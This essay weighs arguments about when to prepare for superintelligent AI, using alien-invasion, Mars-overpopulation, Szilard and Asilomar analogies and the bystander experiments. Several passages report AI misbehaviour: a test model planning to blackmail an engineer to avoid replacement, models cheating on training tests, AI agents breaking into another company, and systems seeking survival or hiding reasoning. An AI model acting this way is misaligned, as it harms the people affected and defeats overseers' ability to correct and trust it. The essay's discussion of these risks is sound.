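### What people could do before the ship is in sight

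The message gives an arrival time and almost nothing else. People could build better telescopes, decide who would speak for the Earth and try to work out what the visitors want. But weapons would probably be useless against a civilisation that can cross interstellar space, so the feeling that people ought to prepare may come more from dread than from a belief that preparing would help.

A few societies in history have had to catch up quickly with a stronger one. In David Brin's novel *Sundiver*, humans meet a galactic civilisation a billion years old, and Brin (2016) says his hero thinks about Meiji-era Japan and the Cherokee of Georgia. Japan rebuilt its army, industry and laws on Western models and kept its independence. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution and printed a newspaper in their own language, but the United States still forced most of them west in 1838. So even good preparation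 can fail. Both nations also learned from foreigners who had already arrived, which is easier than learning from a written message.

Hanson presses this last point against Russell. He argues that nobody has announced anything as definite as an asteroid or a fleet, only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with people in some way at some future time. He compares this to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when the best response would have been to save general resources and wait. But his argument for waiting is temporary, because he expected people to know a lot more "a decade beforehand". If Hinton's timetable is roughly right, that decade has begun, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, has given researchers something definite to study. Someone who accepted Hanson's advice in 2020 could consistently decide to stop waiting now.

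### Where the comparison fails

Nobody in the story doubts that the message is real. According to Wikipedia's *Human Compatible*, David Leslie objected in a *Nature* review of the book that Russell had not shown that a "second intelligent species" would arrive at all. Harris did try to show that one would, arguing that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines unless something destroys civilisation, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. He concluded that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually produce machines more intelligent than people.

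That conclusion does not follow. Machines could start two units below human level and gain half a unit in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. They would improve every year forever but never catch up, because their total gain would never reach one unit. This could happen even if much higher intelligence is physically possible, because the limit may come from the methods people are using. AI progress since 2016 has not looked like this curve. But in that case the forecast rests on the record of progress, which can support only a probable arrival at an uncertain date.

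Experts have disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton about the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that current systems lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports Hinton's reply that the systems were improving on all those fronts. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that he was right about planning. Timing is harder to predict. Hinton admitted in the same session that his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years had been wrong by about a factor of three. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has called Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction unscientific and harmful.

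This uncertainty slightly weakens the case for urgency. If astronomers thought a message had a one in five chance of being genuine, it would still be worth paying people to study it, but it would be harder to justify rebuilding the whole economy around it. The less certain the arrival is, the stronger the case for choosing cheap precautions over expensive ones.

#### Aims of their own

Aliens who send messages already exist and want something. The 2014 version leaves open what they want, and Harari's aliens may be kind, but Hinton's "invasion fleet" is hostile by definition. This makes the story more frightening, but sceptics about AI doubt that it would be hostile, so Hinton has to argue for that separately.

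Hinton argued in Shanghai that AI agents will seek survival and control as a means to their other goals. According to Thompson, LeCun replied that designers would have to put bad intentions in. The psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the premise that there are beings to worry about. In answer to Hinton, he wrote that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, comments that if Hinton is wrong about this, much of the urgency disappears.

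A lack of consciousness in AI weakens the warning less than Lichtenberg suggests. A system that has no experiences can still pursue a goal through a long series of actions, and the danger comes from those actions. Harris argued that people don't hate ants but destroy them without a qualm when they want to put up a building, and that machines could treat people with similar disregard "whether they're conscious or not". If Marcus is right, "alien beings" is a bad description of AI, but the risk of losing control is still open to debate.

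AI's aims are not fixed, which is a reason to fear it less than an alien fleet and to do more work now. Nobody could change what the aliens want before they land. With AI, Hinton said in 2026, people can still make beings "that care about us", although he thinks hardly anyone is putting much effort into it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for doing so. If finding one takes a long time, they have to start well before the systems are powerful.

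#### One landing or many

AI has come in stages, rather than on a particular day like an alien mothership, and each stage gives people some practice with the next. Hinton compares the Hugging Face incident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He expects an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps an attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. He said people could recover from that and it would make them pay attention, which no one could say about the first day of an alien invasion.

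Gradual arrival therefore makes the situation less urgent than the story implies, provided that people learn from the early stages. They may instead get used to those stages, as Hinton worried they would with aliens who speak good English. The last stage could also be quick. Russell wrote in 2019 that several major breakthroughs still separated AI from superintelligence, which left some time to prepare. But he thought that if machines began to improve themselves rapidly before anyone had worked out how to control them, there would be no time left to do so. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton told Channel 4 News that the industry should not be allowed to reach that stage without strict rules and reliable safeguards.

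#### Visitors who have read everything

AI differs from arriving aliens in that companies train it on human writing, can test it as often as they like and can retrain it when they dislike the result. Many current systems also work through a problem in English before they answer, so researchers can read at least some of their reasoning. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton describes one such case. Testers let a model read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, then told it that he was about to replace it. The model planned to blackmail him. The testers could see the plan because it was in English, but Hinton would not be surprised if future systems developed a private language for thinking.

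Learning from human writing makes AI more familiar, and so easier to study, than any alien visitor, but it also carries risks. Hinton points out that the training text includes the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read. An essay in Big Think argues that home-made aliens would be more dangerous than distant ones because they would know people's wants and motives from the moment they arrived, and could use this knowledge to influence them. People would also fear them less because they would seem familiar.

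Russell wrote that the chances of controlling a superintelligent entity from outer space are roughly zero, and that similar arguments apply to AI that people create by methods that guarantee they won't understand it. On that view, how closely AI resembles the aliens depends on how people build it. Today's systems are somewhere between the aliens and AI that its makers fully understand. Hinton says that developers control these systems much as parents control a child, since no engineer can open a neural network and change a few lines to correct its behaviour.

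### Threats from outside and threats people build

The biggest difference between the aliens and AI is that nobody on Earth is building the aliens. Their arrival time is fixed, so people can only choose how soon to start preparing and how hard to work. If preparation takes 15 years and the fleet is 10 years away, people will be 5 years short whatever they do. With the same numbers for AI, they could also decide not to build superintelligence, or to build it at least 5 years later.

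The image of a fleet hides this option, and some people who use the image have talked as though the option did not exist. Harris said that the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". He could imagine only disasters on the scale of nuclear war or an asteroid stopping progress. He wanted a project as large as the Manhattan Project to make AI safe, but he assumed that people would build AI. In July 2025, Hinton saw no chance of stopping AI. His reasons were that it has benefits nuclear weapons lack and that no country will let others inspect its servers. These are arguments about what people are likely to choose, and new laws or a bad accident could change that choice, whereas neither would stop an alien fleet.

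According to The Next Web, Russell rejected a ban on AI research in *Human Compatible* because it would give up a golden opportunity to improve human life and because nobody could say in advance which ideas and equations to forbid. In October 2025, he and about 800 others signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until people could do so safely, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). The two positions are compatible, since most AI research does not aim at superintelligence. The proposed ban would delay superintelligence until people were prepared, whereas they could not delay an alien fleet. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that companies should have to prove that such systems are safe and benefit people, though he granted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI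 than for an aircraft.

Whether anyone can use the option depends on who is choosing. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do it unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. To one company or country, the other developers' AI is something like an alien fleet, because it will arrive whatever that company or country does. The developers can decide together whether it arrives, but they have to reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

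In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and proposed a three-stage plan. He said Anthropic would adopt the first stage unilaterally. Hinton now also wants to slow the race, and he rejects the argument that the West must keep going to stay ahead of China. He can hold this view and still think nobody will stop AI altogether.

The fact that people are building AI is therefore a poor reason for calm. It makes the comparison to an alien invasion less accurate and gives the builders control over many features of what arrives, but that control helps only if they use it in time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that they have this control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but still urges extreme caution about creating agents much more intelligent than humans. Unlike the victims of an invasion, the builders would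 also be responsible for any harm, because they chose to make what caused it.

### Distance in time

The alien message shows that a distant arrival date is not in itself a reason to do nothing. This depends only on some precautions taking a long time, so it holds however kind the visitors are and whoever built the ship. The message cannot show that superintelligence is coming, that it will be hostile or that it will come soon.

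Harris overstated the point when he called the time horizon a non sequitur, because the date matters when compared with the time needed to prepare. The researchers he was answering usually left out the preparation time, and the analogy of the aliens' message makes that omission easy to see.

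## Overpopulation on Mars and the case for waiting

The AI researchers whom Sam Harris criticised used their own analogy, overpopulation on Mars. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February of that year he told a journalist that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that pollution might be killing people in a Martian colony in a few hundred years, and that someone could ask how he could fail to care about them. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes his answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

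Ng used the comparison to calm people about a distant event, which makes it a counter-analogy to the message from arriving aliens. He repeated it for years, usually adding that job losses were the real problem. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng made both points at a conference in San Francisco. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports his view that hype about evil AI helps to whitewash the loss of jobs. By 2023 he had become more combative, and told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt their open-source competitors.

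### Why early work might be wasted

Ng accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he said this was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. Someone who thinks the danger is real can still agree with him about that.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a fuller version of the argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), although he wants people to do much more about such risks. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later find that another risk was more serious, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see clearly. People who start later will also have better tools.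 He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex reached a similar conclusion in 2015 using the example of computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. This is a better analogy than Ng's because hacking did become a serious problem, and Turing's work would probably still have been useless.

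Early work also takes effort away from present problems. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the related claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They also pointed out that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on AI risk. Ng's point still holds for individuals, since a researcher who spends a year on superintelligence cannot spend the same year on job losses.

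All of this can hold even if the danger is not centuries away, but only if people find out what to do early enough to finish it before the danger arrives.

### Replies to Ng

On Mars that is a safe assumption. Settlers would have to land, build a colony and multiply before they could overpopulate the planet, and anyone could count them along the way. If the colony became crowded, people on Earth could stop sending more settlers. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum discussion whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", noticed that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. The comparison is persuasive because of these details, and Ng did not show that AI shares them.

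Stuart Russell argued against the comparison in *Human Compatible*, saying that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. He has also pointed out that Mars cannot support anyone, so a single settler would overpopulate it, which is why people who plan to go there are developing life-support systems.

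This corrects the main flaw in the analogy and makes the problem more urgent. But Russell went too far when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to taking the risk seriously. Travellers to Mars know that they will need oxygen, but AI researchers in 2015 did not know what the equivalent was for superintelligence, so it was reasonable for Ng to doubt whether they could do useful work.

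Ng's confidence that the danger was centuries away was less well supported. He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, since translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated worse. He also wrote that most of AI's value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said that nobody could predict when it would come. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text. Ng was right that AI needed new ideas, but he could not be sure they would take centuries if nobody could predict when they would come. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human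 abilities) on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

#### What people could study in 2015

Alexander tried to answer the doubt about whether early research would be useful. He was more than 95% confident that people would eventually build AI far more capable than themselves and that their survival would then depend on its goals, but only about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015 and should start then, before the need was clear.

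Alexander argued that researchers could already study problems that would affect almost any AI, whatever its design. Nobody, he said, was proposing to write a conscience in 2015 and install it in an AI in 2075. One such problem was reward hacking, which he called by its older name, wireheading. A program trained to maximise a score may find a way to change the score without doing the task, and he had heard of one that set its own score to an absurdly high number. An AI may also follow an instruction literally and defeat its purpose. If it calculates expected rewards, it may obey anyone who promises it a large enough reward, however unlikely that reward is. Alexander compared this research to discovering relativity long before anyone can build a fast spaceship. If people suddenly needed to travel faster than light, they would at least not have to waste years debating basic physics.

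So far, some of the concerns raised in 2015 have proved more relevant than others. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, and the models sometimes cheat on a test instead of doing the task. The worry that systems would take instructions too literally has proved less relevant, because language models usually understand what people mean. The problem about promised rewards has had little influence on how companies make their systems safe. People in 2015 could therefore identify at least one of the main problems, but they could not tell which one it would be.

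Alexander also gave three reasons for not leaving the work to people who will know more. What they learn from weaker systems may mislead them, because an AI might behave well only as long as people can shut it down. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days or months, leaving no time to prepare, as Russell also warned. Hard problems also often take longer than people expect. For example, the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to plan the new field of AI gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. The first reason is the most direct answer to Ng, since it challenges the assumption that knowledge improves steadily as the danger approaches.

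### When waiting is worth it

Economists have studied when it is better to wait for more information. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knew how valuable it would be if left alone. Suppose that a government can flood a valley to build a dam. The dam is equally likely to bring a net benefit of $10 million or a net loss of $8 million, because the valley may contain something irreplaceable. Building now has an expected value of $1 million. If a year's survey would settle the question, the government could wait and build only if the survey showed a net benefit, which has an expected value of $5 million before subtracting the cost of the delay. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than $4 million. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

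The argument depends on the dam being permanent. If the government could drain and restore the valley for free, it could build now and change its mind later. People can stop a research programme if they learn it is pointless, and lose only what they have spent, but they may not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. Option value therefore supports delaying the technology more than delaying preparation, though delaying the technology has drawbacks that need separate discussion. Option value also supports caution about precautions that are hard to reverse, such as a treaty that locks in one technical approach.

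Waiting also has no option value unless the information arrives in time. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that this condition fails for AI, because people are unlikely to learn when transformative AI will come until it is nearly there, and by then they will have only crude responses left. He separately warns against assuming whichever credible date one likes best, and compares officials who do so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual in its list of mistakes. Ord's argument applies to people waiting to learn the date, but not to Ng, who wanted to know what to work on. Researchers have learned a good deal about what to work on since 2015, even though they still don't know the date.

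David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other people depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Ng worried about acting before people understood the problem, while Russell worried about acting after they had lost control of it. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply if they proved wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

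Ord's 2014 essay offers a different way out, which is to do different kinds of work at different times. Work aimed at one specific danger loses value when people do it early, but several other kinds gain value:

- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, because less effort then goes the wrong way.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer if people invest in them early.
- An hour spent recruiting others may produce a hundred hours of work later.
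- Some research has to go through stages in order, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Ord was least certain about the last of these, because business examples suggested a lead of only a couple of years. He recommended spending the following decade mostly on changing direction, training and recruitment, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or would attract academics to the field.

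That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule it is now time for direct work. His 2014 essay relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The two forecasts define the event differently, but their dates are only two years apart, while the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12.

### A worked example

Suppose that a dangerous technology is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 50 years from now, and that preparation takes 15 years. If people start now, they will be ready in year 15, and the chance that they are too late is the chance that the technology arrives between years 5 and 15, which is 10 out of 45, or 22%. If they wait 10 years to start, they will be ready in year 25, and the chance that they are too late is 20 out of 45, or 44%.

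Ng would object that the early work is less useful. If work in the first 10 years is only half as useful, it achieves what 5 years of later work would, and people need another 10 years to finish. They will then be ready in year 20, with a 33% chance of being too late.

| Plan | Ready in year | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, all work fully useful | 15 | 22% |
| Start now, first 10 years half as useful | 20 | 33% |
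| Start now, first 10 years a tenth as useful | 24 | 42% |
| Start in 10 years | 25 | 44% |

Starting now is therefore much better than waiting, even if half of the early work is wasted. If early work is worth a tenth as much as later work, which is roughly Ord's pessimistic figure for specific research, ten years of it reduces the chance of being unready by only two percentage points. Whether that is worth ten years of effort depends on how bad the danger is and what else the same people could do.

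The example assumes that the danger is real, that it will certainly arrive within 50 years, and that being slightly late is as bad as being very late. If partial preparation helps, the table understates the value of early work. The example also treats early work as harmless, although it could commit people to a bad policy or speed up the technology.

It also assumes that the job doesn't get easier with time. Suppose that after 10 years, progress elsewhere lets people do all 15 years' worth of preparation in 5. Those who waited until then would be ready in year 15, with a 22% chance of being too late. People who had already done a third of the job would be ready in about year 13, with a 19% chance. The progress shrinks the advantage of an early start from 11 percentage points to about 4. But in this model early starters never finish later than people who wait, as long as their work does no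 harm, so the case for waiting rests entirely on the resources the early work uses.

Recruitment can do better than direct research. If people spend the first 10 years training others, and the larger group then does the whole job in half the time, they will be ready halfway through year 18. That leaves a 28% chance of being too late, compared with 33% for direct research that is only half useful. Recruitment works only if the new people can work in parallel, which they can't if each stage depends on the last.

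The date may be the least realistic assumption for AI in 2026. Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 12. If preparation takes 15 years, people who start now are more likely than not to finish too late, so they would also need precautions they can complete sooner.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the atomic bomb

Russell often answers sceptics with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and was still thinking about it as he walked along Southampton Row in London. In the version Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson, Szilard worked out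 how to release the energy the next day, and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Rutherford's remark was more reasonable than the story implies. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, which was a hopeless way to produce power. Another version of the remark covers only the means and knowledge then available. Ng similarly said that he saw no realistic path from the AI systems of 2015 to a hostile one. Both men may have been right about existing methods, but neither could rule out a method that nobody had thought of.

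Rutherford may not have been complacent. The historian John Jenkin argues that he knew neutrons might release atomic energy, and publicly dismissed the idea to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the standard example of an expert's complacency was an early attempt at secrecy. But his private motive is hard to prove, and his public remark would have sounded the same whether or not he believed it.

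Szilard's response seems to be a clear example of successful early action. In 2015 Katja Grace studied it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. She wanted to know whether anyone had ever successfully prepared for a new kind of danger about fifteen years ahead, with little support from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. MIRI had an obvious interest in finding such a case, but her conclusions were not very encouraging.

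In 1934 Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that cause more reactions. According to Grace's account, quoted in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after Szilard warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and the patent achieved neither.

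The historian Alex Wellerstein is more critical in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). He thinks Szilard filed the patent to get the British to pay for research, and that they had good reason to refuse. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, and Szilard was imagining a different process for which he had no experimental evidence. Many details in the patent were wrong. Wellerstein says that people who call the patent visionary have to ignore these mistakes, and he sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work.

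Szilard's early thinking also helped him see, as soon as he heard about fission in early 1939, that it might be the reaction he had been looking for. Wellerstein thinks that nobody was better prepared to notice. Szilard quickly set up an experiment, which showed that fission releases extra neutrons. He also asked other physicists not to publish on chain reactions. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published his own neutron measurements. MIRI reports that his paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

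MIRI concludes that Szilard's secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, although that project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Wellerstein considers the campaign Szilard's most important contribution because it got physicists to review sensitive papers before publication, a system that later developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. But the campaign began only six years before the first bomb, so it is better evidence for acting quickly once the facts are known than for acting fifteen years ahead.

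Popular histories often say that the Manhattan Project began with the letter Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The letter did lead to a government committee on uranium, but both MIRI and Wellerstein doubt that the committee sped up the bomb. Wellerstein credits a British report of 1941 and Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator it persuaded, though he acknowledges that he puts this more strongly than most historians do. The letter is also an odd example of reducing a risk. Szilard wanted the United States to get the bomb before Germany, and if the letter had worked as the popular story says, it would have brought nuclear weapons sooner.

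### The Asilomar meeting

In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from a potentially cancer-causing virus with other DNA, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg stopped after another scientist raised concerns. New methods soon made such experiments much easier, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some of them. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that scientists everywhere respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

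The scientists at Asilomar were preparing for experiments they could already do, although people often cite the conference as proof that scientists can deal with a danger in advance. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Berg remembered discussing the long-term benefits of the technology, but not its long-term risks. Asilomar therefore provides almost no evidence about whether it is worth preparing fifteen years ahead.

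The dangers also turned out to be almost nonexistent. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind and complained at the meeting that nobody could measure the risks. Scientists still disagree about whether the organisers should have known better. Grace points out that people who take precautions against an unlikely catastrophe expect them to prove unnecessary most of the time, so the outcome alone does not show that the precautions were a mistake.

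She is less sure that the rules would have worked against a real danger. If an organism able to destroy civilisation would escape from a laboratory about once a month, and the rules halved that rate, they would have delayed the expected escape by only about a month.

Asilomar did have one clear benefit that didn't depend on the danger being real. Scientists from other fields had been rushing into the work without knowing how to handle microbes safely, and the meeting forced them to learn. The rules were also easy to relax, and the authorities relaxed them as evidence of safety came in. This is close to what Collingridge recommended a few years later, and it limited the harm from the false alarm.

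Historians disagree about who benefited. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the scientists adopted the rules partly because they feared that the federal government would impose stricter ones. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that worry about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most attendees were excited about getting on with the research. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. Scheffler (2025) offers another interpretation based on Greater Boston, where outside control evidently did not drive the industry away. The city of Cambridge banned the research for a time and then put it under the oversight of a board made up mostly of non-scientists, and the area now has the densest cluster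 of biotechnology companies in the world.

The organisers also left military uses off the agenda, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme that involved members of its delegation. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. He concludes that people need to debate a technology before anyone can make money from it, and that it is already too late to do so with AI.

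## The smoke-filled room and the missing fire alarm

Anyone who waits to prepare for a danger needs a way to know when to start. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that people waiting for a clear sign that advanced AI is close will never get one in time. He based the argument on a psychology experiment in which students kept filling in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room.

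### The 1968 experiment

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described the experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university, and each student first filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. While he wrote, the researchers blew harmless white smoke through a vent in the wall. They watched for up to six minutes, by which time the smoke was thick enough to blur the view across the room.

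Some students waited alone. Others sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and kept writing. The rest waited in groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 24 | 75% |
| One participant and two calm actors | 10 | 10% |
| Three real participants | 8 | 38% |

The 38% is the share of groups in which anyone reported the smoke, though some later papers give it as the share of people. If each member of a group had been as likely to act as a student on his own, the chance of all three failing to report it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so about 98% of the groups should have reported the smoke. Only three of the eight did. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

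The students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. They took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley largely accepted this explanation. They thought each student was unsure, looked to see whether the others were worried, and saw people who were also keeping calm while they made up their minds. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

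In another experiment, participants heard someone in a different room having what sounded like an epileptic fit. Those who thought four other people could also hear it were less likely to help, and slower to do so, than those who thought only they could hear it. Nobody could see anybody else, so fear of looking foolish is a weak explanation. Latané and Darley suggested that people in groups feel less responsible because they assume someone else will act, which FORRT's *Bystander Effect* calls diffusion of responsibility. A person might ignore AI risk for the same reason, and learning that everyone else is worried would not necessarily help.

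### What later research changed

Latané and Darley took up the subject after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, when newspapers reported that dozens of neighbours had watched and done nothing. That report was badly wrong, but according to *bystander apathy*, a chapter of an online introduction to psychology, the researchers who publicised the errors in 2007 still thought the experiments were sound.

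Many later studies have found that people are less likely to help when others are present, as Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) note in *The Bystander-Effect*, their review of the research. The review found a weaker effect in dangerous situations, according to *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*. In an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer and others, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. The Psychologist reports that when the man was small, 50% of people on their own went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and menacing, the figures were 44% and 40%.

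Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, go further and say the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. They cite security-camera footage from three countries showing that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public fights and assaults. This doesn't quite contradict the older work, because each person in a crowd of ten can be much less likely to act than they would be alone, and somebody may still act.

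A fight is also easier to recognise than a wisp of smoke. Given the later research, the 1968 result therefore applies mainly when people are unsure whether there is an emergency. Warnings about AI are one such case, so in this respect Yudkowsky chose a suitable analogy.

### Why no alarm will ring

Yudkowsky put more weight on embarrassment than Latané and Darley had. He could not remember ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke from under a door is much stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, yet people feel awkward reacting to smoke and walk out calmly when an alarm rings. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more at the alarm. He concluded that an alarm works mostly by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that everyone else has heard it, and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

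The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. People in groups hold back from acting on ambiguous signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm frees them by making it common knowledge that they can leave without embarrassment.
3. Nothing will do this for advanced AI until it is too late to prepare.
4. So people should act on the ambiguous signs they already have.

He defended the third step partly with history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people doing the work could not predict these advances, outsiders were even less likely to.

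These examples are selective, since experts have also said that fusion power was decades away and been right. Yudkowsky accepted that such forecasts are sometimes correct, but he argued that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to an expert whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is little help in predicting when it will come.

He had also tested some experts at a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months one reached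 about 70%. They passed 90% in 2019, around when the two years ran out or soon after. The forecast may have been right, but it gave almost no warning that programs would soon pass 90%.

A 2017 survey of 352 researchers, led by Katja Grace, gave him another reason to distrust long forecasts. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was even odds within 44 years. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their forecast was 121 years. The 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question shows that the forecasts were unreliable, but not that they were too long.

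Yudkowsky also thought that people would explain away each success. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that a machine could play chess without being generally intelligent, and they could say the same of any later achievement. Sceptical researchers said that certain signs would convince them, such as AI that seemed intelligent in conversation or their own work no longer feeling difficult. He thought these signs would appear only when human-level AI was already there or nearly so.

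#### The assumption about time

Even without an alarm, waiting for general agreement is a mistake only if preparation takes longer than the time between that agreement and the technology's arrival. Yudkowsky expected that time to be very short, perhaps a year or two, and possibly zero.

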